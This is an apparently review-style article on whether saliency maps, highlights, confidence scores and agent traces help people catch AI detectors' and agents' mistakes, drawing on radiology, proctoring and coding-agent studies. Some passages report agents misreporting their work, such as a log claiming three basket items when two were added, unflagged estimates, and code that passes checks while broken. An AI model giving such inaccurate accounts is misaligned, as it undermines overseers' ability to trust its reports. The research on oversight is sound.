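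Other signs may survive in forms that people can't see unaided. StyleGAN3 leaves tiny oval and diamond patterns in the skin that become clear only under magnification, so a zoom button would be more useful than a heatmap. For *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), Murphy, Cook and Cuve trained simple models to detect face swaps in video from the rhythm and smoothness of facial movements. The best one was right for 66% of 94 test videos, all from an existing public collection of fakes. It relied on how the movement changes over time, which colouring a region of a single frame would not show. The models and the human participants also relied on different cues, even where their answers agreed, so a viewer might agree with such a model and still find its explanation baffling.

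Some texts may contain nothing useful to highlight. When Creo and Ranganath inspected texts that TELL had misclassified, they often could not find any specific sign of AI or human authorship. A detector could still classify such texts correctly by combining thousands of weak statistical hints, but no highlighted sentence would let a reader check its answer. An honest display would then show the verdict with a measured error rate instead of highlights.

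More troublingly, Josephs and colleagues suggest that when a platform can identify a fake from a digital watermark or other data attached to the file, software could add distortions to the video even if it had no visible artifacts. This might well warn people effectively, but an overseer who has to decide whether the detector is right needs to know whether the distortions exaggerate artifacts in the video or were added where there were none.

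## Whether saliency maps help people catch a detector's mistakes

When people classify images with a detector's help, saliency maps tend to be useful only if the detector is right, so they do little for an overseer whose job is to catch its mistakes. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Most detectors are right about most items, so a display that makes people agree with the detector more often will raise the average even if they stop noticing its errors.

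### How a better average can hide more missed errors

Suppose a detector is right about 900 of 1,000 X-rays and wrong about 100. A doctor reviews every verdict, and the hospital then adds a saliency map that makes the verdicts more convincing.

| Display | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 |
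| Verdict and map | 864 of 900 (96%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 894 |

The doctor's accuracy rises from 87.0% to 89.4%, but the number of detector errors the doctor misses rises from 40 to 70. With detector mistakes as the target, d' falls from about 1.53 to 1.23, which means the doctor has become worse at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. The doctor has also become more reluctant to object.

If the detector is right on a share p of the items, then

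change in accuracy = p × (change when it is right) + (1 − p) × (change when it is wrong).

Here the average gain is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30, or 2.4 percentage points. If the detector were right 99% of the time, the same two effects would give an average gain of 5.6 points. The average therefore reflects missed errors less as detectors improve. To measure how well people catch errors, an experiment has to include enough wrong verdicts and report the results for them separately.

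### Which tasks gain from saliency maps

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 experiments from 52 publications on saliency maps for images. It covers only experiments that used real networks and real maps, and only measures of performance such as accuracy, speed or agreement with the AI. It leaves out ratings of trust and preference because people often like maps that do not help them. It sets no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing, so its conclusions rest partly on weak studies.

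Some of the experiments used AI-focused tasks, such as predicting a network's answer or spotting a bias in it. Others used image-focused tasks, in which people classified the image themselves with the network's help. Saliency maps often made no difference or did harm, and they helped less often in the image-focused tasks. In AI-focused tasks they usually helped only when the network was wrong, while in image-focused tasks they usually helped only when it was right.

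This reversal makes sense if people assume that the network will be right. They will then predict its correct answers without help, so a map can add something only when the network is about to make a mistake. The experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this, since maps helped people predict a network's wrong answers but made them worse at predicting its right ones. But in an image-focused task, the map points people to the evidence for the network's answer, which helps if that answer is right but directs them to evidence for a wrong answer if it isn't.

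An overseer usually has to judge the image and also notice when the detector is wrong, and saliency maps rarely helped when people had to do both. Changing the attribution method seems unlikely to fix this, because Müller found that the choice of method had surprisingly little effect.

Whether saliency maps appear to help depends heavily on what researchers compare them with. Müller cites a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered explanations of all kinds. It found that people given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no AI, but no better than people given the advice alone. A vendor that compares doctors who see a verdict and a map with doctors who have no AI could therefore credit the map with a benefit that comes from the verdict.

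Even in tasks that focus on the AI, the gains from saliency maps can be small. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results. The network had recognised the object in six of these examples, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each example.

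Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045) and the 50% expected from random guessing. Over 14 photographs, the difference between the two groups is less than one correct prediction per person.

The maps did help people learn which features the network was sensitive to. In one example from the paper, the map for a correctly recognised train highlighted the rails beneath it. In another, the network detected a train that wasn't there, and the map highlighted edges that looked like rails. But someone who knows that a network uses rails still can't easily tell whether it will recognise a particular train on a particular track.

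Maps may be especially unhelpful for objects the network misses. In pilot tests, Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that maps were more informative for recognised objects than for missed or wrongly reported ones, so they included more of the recognised objects. This is probably because a map shows the evidence that went into a score. If a network misses a black cat on a black sofa because it never picked up the evidence for the cat, the map may have nothing useful to highlight.

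### Radiographers with right and wrong advice

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, report results separately for the detector's right and wrong verdicts. In 2021 they recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for pathology, such as fractures, in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three of 21 examinations and answered first without help, then after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and again after seeing the detector's verdict with a percentage confidence. The detector had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

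| Participants | Detector's verdict | Accuracy without AI | After heatmap | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

By the end, right verdicts had raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points and wrong ones had lowered it by 9.6. Qualified radiographers' accuracy rose by 14.7 points with right verdicts and fell by 4.3 with wrong ones. Analysing everyone together, the researchers found a statistically significant gain with right verdicts but reported no significant fall with wrong ones, so the harm from wrong verdicts could be partly or wholly due to chance.

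The unaided answers suggest that these participants could have been useful overseers. They did better on the examinations that the detector got wrong than on those it got right, so they and the detector tended to fail on different cases. Such a team can correct many errors if the person knows when to accept the detector's answer and when to overrule it. But participants in both groups moved towards the detector's answers on average, whether it was right or wrong.

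People could not reliably spot mistakes from the confidence percentage. The detector gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence in one of the paper's examples and a right one with only 83.6% confidence in another.

The heatmap reduced accuracy most clearly on examinations that contained pathology. Average accuracy on these fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the verdict. Both changes were statistically significant. Participants may have done worse with the heatmap because they did not yet know which verdict it was explaining.

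The heatmap always came first, so the experiment can't measure how much a heatmap adds once people have seen the verdict. Participants also judged heatmaps one image at a time but judged verdicts for a whole examination. Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone, and these poor viewing conditions may explain why unaided accuracy was close to guessing.

Across both groups, the detector's correct verdicts raised people's accuracy by 13.4 points and its wrong ones lowered it by 4.8. If a detector that was right 95% of the time had the same effects, the average gain would be about 12.5 points. People would still be just as likely to accept each of its mistakes, but this would barely affect the average.

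### An inaccurate map with a correct verdict

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that overseers could catch errors by rejecting a verdict whenever its map highlights the wrong place. In 2022, twelve UK radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses each examined 18 sets of X-rays. They marked any pathology they saw, then compared their marks with a Grad-CAM map.

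Of the 144 images in which the radiographers had found pathology, the map matched none of the marked areas in 66 (45.8%), some of them in 46 and all of them in 32. Yet the detector's verdict agreed with the radiographers' majority opinion on 26 of 30 examinations. If both rates applied to the same 100 images, about 46 maps would be off target and about 13 verdicts would be wrong, so at least 33 off-target maps would accompany a correct verdict. This is only a rough guide, because the study assessed the maps on single images with pathology but the verdicts on whole examinations, with and without pathology.

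In 216 responses, the radiographers said only twice that they would change their minds after seeing the AI's output, and 35 times that they might. The researchers had no independent diagnoses and used the radiographers' own majority opinion as the correct answer, so we can't tell whether the radiographers were right to keep their original opinions, or how accurate they were when the detector was right or wrong.

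Radiographers' trust in the detector was more closely related to their agreement with its map (a rank correlation of 0.58 in absolute value) than to their agreement with its verdict (0.37). They trusted it more when its map matched what they had already found. Trust could therefore be a poor guide in the cases that matter most. If a radiographer and the detector both mistake a normal line in the bone for a fracture, the map will match what the radiographer found, and the radiographer will trust the detector more even though both are wrong.

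### Explanations in clinical AI

Results for doctors and other clinicians are similarly mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI advice. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

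Three studies in the review found that explanations were more likely to lower performance when the advice was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of it. Two of these three are also among the five in which explanations improved performance overall. In both, as in the hypothetical hospital, the better average hides an increase in missed errors.

One of those two studies also found that clinicians performed better with explanations of the individual case than with general information about the model. Explanations of the individual case therefore seem to be more persuasive, which helps only when the advice is correct. Two other studies compared different ways of explaining an individual case and found no difference in performance.

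In two studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust or understanding when the advice was wrong, which should help people reject it. But a fall in trust is only an indirect sign of better decisions, and the review found few studies that measured both.

The six studies with no effect include a randomised survey by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in which clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from case descriptions. Jackson and colleagues also list this survey among the studies in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy, so explanations do not seem to have protected the clinicians from a bad model.

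A hospital can't use the tally of five, six and two to decide whether to buy a particular display, because the tally gives each study equal weight, however large or careful, and covers every kind of explanation, not only saliency maps. Of the 45 studies in the whole review, 12 used simulated AI and only two took place in real clinics. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was unreliable.

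The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which rules out the 2024 radiography study. The 2025 study came out just after the review's search ended in May 2025, so it is evidence the review did not cover.

### Highlighted sentences

Highlighted text has been no better at helping people catch errors. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people whether medical articles belonged to the topics that a simple word-based classifier had assigned. Participants read 12 titles and abstracts without help and another 12 with a confidence score and highlighted sentences. They didn't know that half the assigned topics were wrong.

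| Measure | Text only | With score and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct topics accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Wrong topics rejected | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Time per article | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Participants' confidence (1–7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |

(The rejection rates follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.) The display led to statistically significant increases in the time people took and in their confidence, but none of the differences in accuracy was significant. The experiment always showed the score and the highlights together, so it can't separate their effects.

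The way the software chose its colours may have made errors harder to find. For each sentence, the classifier estimated a probability P that the sentence belonged to the topic, and the highlight's strength was

strength = max(0, P − 0.5) ÷ 0.5.

A sentence with a P of 0.1, which is strong evidence against the topic, therefore gets 0, the same as a sentence with a P of 0.5, which is not evidence either way. Saliency maps that set negative values to 0 lose the same information, but here the instructions made this worse by saying that unhighlighted sentences contained no evidence. Without the display, participants had trouble finding convincing evidence to disagree with the classifier, so the evidence the colours left out could have helped them.

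Highlights can also stop people from reading the rest of the text. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) studied a classifier that labelled online comments as toxic, and found that highlighting did not help people detect its mistakes. According to Qu and colleagues, participants often made mistakes because they completely ignored unhighlighted text that contained relevant evidence. The classifier in that study was less accurate than people working alone, so its readers risked more by reading only what was highlighted.

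### When a map can expose a mistake

The best argument for saliency maps is that they can reveal when a model reaches its answers for the wrong reasons. For example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, people saw some of its predictions and said whether they would trust it. Their trust rightly fell after they saw explanations that exposed its reliance on snow. Selvaraju and colleagues' maps revealed a similar fault in the network that distinguished doctors from nurses by their faces and hair.

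These examples worked because the right and wrong reasons were in separate parts of the picture, and the viewer already knew which part should matter. Someone who can recognise a wolf doesn't need training to see that snow is irrelevant.

The snow map is better evidence about the classifier than about any single answer, because it would highlight snow behind a wolf correctly labelled as a wolf and behind a husky mislabelled as one. It therefore helps someone decide whether to use the classifier at all. An overseer who has to catch individual errors needs to know that the classifier relies on snow and also look at the animal in each picture. The example was also easy, with two categories and one obvious bias. The same people gave their opinions before and after seeing the explanations, and there was no comparison group.

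A saliency map that misses the relevant region helps an overseer judge a single item only if such misses are much more common with wrong verdicts than with right ones. Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and its map misses the relevant region on 60% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the right ones. An overseer who rejected every verdict with such a miss would catch 60 errors but also reject 360 correct verdicts. A map that highlighted the relevant region would lower the chance of an error only from 10% to about 7%. If the map missed the region on just 5% of the right verdicts, the overseer would still catch 60 errors but reject only 45 correct verdicts. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM are unlikely to do this well if the 2024 radiography results are typical.

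Maps are most misleading when the detector uses the right part of the image but misclassifies what is there. If it mistakes a harmless line in a wrist bone for a fracture, the map will highlight the line. A real fracture could appear in the same place, so the false flag looks reasonable to the viewer. A more faithful map would not help, because the detector did use that part of the image.

In interviews afterwards, Qu and colleagues found that the highlights sometimes helped participants catch the classifier's mistakes and sometimes misled them. One highlighted sentence contained words related to the assigned topic but described future research instead of the study's own subject, so a participant who read it properly could see why the classifier had made a mistake. In other cases, participants saw a high confidence score and the expected words in the highlighted sentences, took the words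 as proof, and agreed with a wrong topic without checking the context.

### Wrong verdicts without a map

People also miss errors when there is no saliency map, so maps can't be the only cause. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They were more accurate on pairs that the recognition system got right and less accurate on pairs it got wrong.

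In five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, people worked with a system that was right more than 90% of the time. Most people did better with its help, but the average team of person and system still did far worse than the system alone. People missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions. Simply encouraging them to agree more, or to object more, would have fixed one of these problems but made the other worse.

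Mueller and colleagues' own experiments used a real system that was right on all 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people. One group of 54 Londoners saw the system's similarity score, and another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount in d', a measure of how well they told matches from mismatches, but nobody was as accurate as the system. People who saw only the verdict were more inclined to say "match", and so made more errors on the pairs that showed different people.

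The score also made people appropriately cautious when it was close to the system's threshold. They changed their confidence less on those pairs, while people who saw only the verdict changed theirs by similar amounts on every pair. That caution could help people catch errors if a system's mistakes tend to be close calls. But this system made no mistakes, so doubting its verdicts could only lower accuracy, and the experiments can't show whether the score helps when the system is wrong.

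False accusations of cheating are a more direct test of whether people catch a detector's mistakes. People take the Duolingo English Test online at home, and trained proctors review the recordings. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk by a Duolingo engineer (Lee, 2026), describes an experiment from the company's 2025 paper *When Machines Mislead*. The experiment involved a detector for copy-typing, which means transcribing a text instead of composing an answer.

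The researchers took past sessions in which nobody had cheated, added fake alerts pointing to specific moments, and mixed these sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the false alerts, although they regularly scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks. The routine checks evidently didn't show how the proctors would respond to a false alert.

Duolingo then changed its guidelines without changing the detector or the screen. The new guidelines described an alert as preliminary and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. A saliency map could not serve as that evidence because it comes from the same model as the verdict.

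| Guidelines | False alerts rejected | Genuine alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 9% |
| New | 71% | 13% |

The proctors seem to have become better at telling false alerts from genuine ones (d' rose from about 1.34 to 1.68, treating a false alert as the target) and more willing to reject both kinds. The rates are estimates from a statistical model, based on two studies run one after the other, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed.

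The new guidelines could lower average accuracy while protecting more honest test takers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are false. The proctors would make about 110 errors under the old guidelines and 138 under the new ones, because the extra genuine alerts they rejected would outnumber the extra false ones they caught. But the number of honest test takers wrongly found to have cheated would drop from 25 to about 15, which matters because the exam's results can affect university places and visas. Total errors would fall only if more than 16% of alerts were false.

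## Showing people what AI agents and language models did

A copy-typing alert points a Duolingo proctor to one moment in a video. Someone checking the work of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, may instead have a record of hundreds of actions with no sign of which ones matter. A long written answer poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A detector can score every token (a word or part of one) or every step, but the display then has to reduce thousands of scores to something a person can understand.

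### Many scores, one display

Suppose a detector scores each token of a 200-token answer for how likely it is to be false. It gives 196 tokens a score of 0.02 and four a score of 0.95, perhaps because the answer is sound apart from one wrong date. The mean is

(196 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.95) ÷ 200 = 0.039,

while the maximum is 0.95. An overseer who saw "4%" would probably let the answer through, and one who saw "95%" might throw all of it away. The table compares this answer with some others. A span is an unbroken run of tokens that all score above 0.5.

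| Scores in a 200-token answer | Mean | Maximum | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring tokens at 0.95, the rest at 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.95 | One, of 4 tokens |
| Four scattered tokens at 0.95, the rest at 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.95 | Four, of 1 token each |
| Every token at 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 | None |
| 40 neighbouring tokens at 0.95, the rest at 0.02 | 0.206 | 0.95 | One, of 40 tokens |
| 60 tokens at 0.45, the rest at 0.02 | 0.149 | 0.45 | None |

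The mean doesn't show where the suspicious tokens are, how long each run lasts or how many runs there are. It can't distinguish one glaring error from a faint doubt about everything. It also falls as the text gets longer, so the same four tokens in a 2,000-token answer would give a mean of only 0.022. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) try a similar average as an exploratory sign of deception. They average the probabilities a model gave to the tokens it wrote, across its whole response and reasoning. One confident lie in a page of ordinary prose would barely change that average.

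The maximum hides the same three things. As a text gets longer, it doesn't shrink, but it produces more false alarms. If each token in a harmless answer independently had a 0.1% chance of a score high enough to set off an alarm, 18% of 200-token answers and 86% of 2,000-token answers would set one off.

Highlighted spans show the position, length and number of the alarms. They omit everything below the threshold, which is why the last answer in the table looks clean, and the reader still has to scroll through the text to find the highlights. A ranked list puts the worst passages first, which suits an overseer with little time. But it removes the passages from their original order and context, and a list of the top five looks the same whether there were five alarms or fifty.

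None of these displays can show a fault that the detector missed because it checked each step separately. For example, an agent might open a customer's file at step 12 and email an outside address at step 90. Each action could be harmless on its own, but together they could leak the customer's data.

### How detectors score tokens

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) describes a compromise between the mean and the maximum of the token scores. Its detector looks for hallucinations, which are false or unfounded statements by a language model. It scores each token from the model's internal states, the numbers the network computes as it writes, and then uses only the highest-scoring tenth or so. In the 200-token example, that means 21 tokens, whose average score is 0.20.

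Training needs only a label for each whole answer, right or wrong. It raises the highest token scores in wrong answers and lowers them in right answers. This worked slightly better than reading the last token alone. On one set of trivia questions, the AUC (here the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one) was 0.897 against 0.890 with one model and 0.903 against 0.873 with another. But the answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was never far from the error, and the results are weak evidence of how well this works on an answer several pages long. Because the detector learned from whole-answer labels and not from marked errors, a highlight based on its scores would show which tokens helped to classify the answer, and these may only be near the wrong word.

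Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, train a detector to locate errors within an answer. The training data are answers to maths problems written by GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Four other language models mark fragments of each answer as wrong. For each model, software matches the fragments to the exact text and gives tokens inside them a 1 and all other tokens a 0. It then averages these values across the models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. If three of four equally weighted models always mark a token, its target is 0.75. A small model learns to predict these targets, and the display joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span.

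A score of 0.75 therefore predicts how much other models would agree that a token is wrong, which may not be the probability that it is wrong. Older detectors of this kind score whole steps of a solution, but they work only on text that divides cleanly into steps.

On wrong answers to four sets of maths problems, the largest version had an F1 of 64% to 69%. F1 combines the share of highlighted tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are highlighted. If both shares were 65%, F1 would also be 65%, and the detector would misplace about a third of its highlighting and miss about a third of the wrong tokens. On right answers, the largest version left 96% to 99% of tokens unmarked, which means about three to eight false marks in a 200-token answer. The reference labels came from two stronger language models, although human raters judged the annotations to be good.

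Both papers measured only the detector's accuracy and did not test whether showing readers the highlights would help them catch more errors. Results for simpler highlights are a reason for caution. People misread coloured words, and highlighting sentences did not significantly improve participants' accuracy in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Highlights also can't mark what an answer leaves out, because a missing fact has no tokens to highlight.

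### Errors that people miss in an agent's record

Omissions and unstated assumptions mattered a great deal when people checked an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. It displays a trace that lists the plan and every action, with screenshots and summaries of groups of actions.

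In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

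In another task, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to a basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held two. Summaries are riskier than rounding or thresholding because a summary written by a model can add something false, while rounding and thresholding only lose information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that auditors compare such summaries with the raw log of actions.

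For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with each requirement ticked or unticked. Participants judged tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o, also a 2024 model, had finished.

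| Display | Right outputs judged correctly | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 92% | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 83% | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 100% | 65% | 542 seconds |

The ranking is uncertain because each display came with its own tasks, so the specification may have had the easier errors, and because the percentages for wrong outputs correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Participants' written comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because a sensible sequence of steps looks the same whether the agent carried them out well or badly. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays conveyed unwarranted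 confidence.

### A redesign that raised confidence

The third study tested a new interface with 12 new participants, who judged outputs from an agent running on GPT-5. The interface kept the full trace and added a list of assumptions and a list of requirements, with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. Clicking on an item took the reader to the highlighted evidence in the text and screenshots. Each participant judged four outputs with the old display and four with the new one. Half the outputs were wrong.

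Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old display to 77.1% with the new one, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display, and that the small gain came from accepting two correct outputs they had rejected with the old one.

They spent less time on the errors they caught, an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this as a benefit of the design, but the 95% interval for the effect includes zero. The effect on participants' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 7, is more troubling.

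| Output and judgement | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right output, accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Wrong output, accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Wrong output, rejected | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the old display, people who accepted an output were less confident when it was wrong, so a manager could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. With the new display, this difference in confidence disappeared. The average confidence for missed errors comes from only 11 judgements per display, and the 95% interval for the rise barely excludes zero, so a larger study might find a smaller effect.

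The ticks may be part of the cause, as the researchers suggest. The researchers had filled in the list from the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even if the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement. The participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays, and few people would take that trouble in ordinary use.

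### Planted defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves, so they knew what there was to find. Their 36 participants, who could write at least basic Python, used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect that made automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

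Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied greatly between tasks, but their average confidence that their solution met the requirements barely changed.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | 8% | 4.08 |
| Build class attendance lists | Drops people who attend a second class | 25% | 4.08 |
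| Report machine status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.83 |
| Total up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

Each row covers only 11 or 12 people, but a gap between 8% and 75% is too large to dismiss as noise. Reviewers reported a confidence of 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect, so their ratings would not have revealed which tasks were going badly.

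Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship.

### Checks that pass either way

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But many of these checks would have given the same result whether or not the code was faulty.

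Suppose an overseer of the billing task thinks it equally likely that the code does or doesn't ignore refunds. The example supplied with the task runs correctly in both cases, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 after one run or fifty. A test with a cancelled charge is more relevant, but it doesn't expose this defect either. A test with a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund does, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives $40.

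Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants examined a specific risk in the requirements, and 35 of these produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Five people then misread that evidence. The other 30 recognised the problem, and 26 of them fixed it. (Two further fixes came about in other ways.)

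The five misreadings are a clear loss in use, since the revealing output was on the screen. The generic checks are harder to classify. The faulty code was also on the screen, but the word "pass" did not show which requirements the checks had covered, and that omission is a loss in the display. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems make clear what a passing check establishes and which requirements remain untested, but they did not try this.

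The amount of typing and mouse movement during a review did not distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements were not a reliable sign. People who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, possibly because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

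After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

### What developers do in practice

Interviews suggest that professionals use the same weak signals on purpose, to save time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used software agents several times a week. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of the checking they described came afterwards, and it relied on four shortcuts:

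- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations and its summaries of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with a language or library they didn't know.

The first shortcut resembles the "reasonable process" that led people to accept wrong answers from Magentic-UI, and the second lets silent defects go unnoticed. With the fourth, developers check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers to the same prompt, but such agreement is good evidence only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

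Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. An agent may change code elsewhere each time it fixes a problem, so a careful reviewer has to reread everything. Some developers did, and one approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Beforehand, many also forbade certain actions or split the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

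Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and the study recorded what participants said they did, not how many errors they let through. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and skipping the live record is easier to defend for a job that takes a few minutes than for one that runs all night.

### Planting errors as a running check

If neither confidence nor activity shows whether reviewers are catching errors, an organisation can plant errors and count how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose this for people who oversee agents. They call the planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining.

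Their paper argues for the idea but does not test it. Duolingo's fake alerts showed that planted errors can reveal a weakness, but that was an experiment, not a permanent programme, so it doesn't show that a steady supply of planted errors keeps reviewers alert.

The results from *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants as canaries. The same programmers would look far more competent if every canary resembled the refund defect than if every one resembled the defect with back-to-back classes. Canaries therefore need to resemble the mistakes the agent makes, including ones that pass the automatic tests.

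The other difficulty is that a reminder may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, the extra care people take after missing a canary could disappear after one correct task.

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 canaries (planted errors) has a measured rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to tell a struggling reviewer from a good one. With 100 canaries at the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%, but somebody would have to remove many more planted errors before the work is used. Planting also makes errors more common, which tends to raise the share that people find, so the measured rate may be higher than the rate for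 real errors before the programme began. The higher prevalence might still be useful if it keeps reviewers looking.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reviewers whose jobs depended on catching canaries, or planted errors, could learn to recognise them without getting better at finding real errors.

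## Measuring what a display removes and what people fail to use

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors may have overlooked evidence of the other 8 on the screen, or the screen may not have shown it. To tell these cases apart, an organisation needs to know how many errors an ideal reader could have caught with the same screen.

### The value of a display

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, define such a reader for charts, and the definition works for other displays too. Their ideal reader knows how often each thing the display can show goes with each true answer, and always gives the answer with the best expected payoff. The payoff is the number of points for each combination of answer and truth, such as −100 for a miss. R(V), the ideal reader's average payoff with display V, takes the best expected payoff for each thing v that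 the display can show and weights it by how often v appears:

R(V) = sum over v of P(v) × max over answers a of E[payoff(a, truth) | v].

The value of the display is then

value of V = R(V) − R(∅),

where R(∅) is the best average payoff without the display. A reader without the display still knows the prevalence and the costs, so they give whichever single answer is best on average.

Suppose a calibrated detector gives each of 1,000 items one of four scores.

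| Score | Items | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 |
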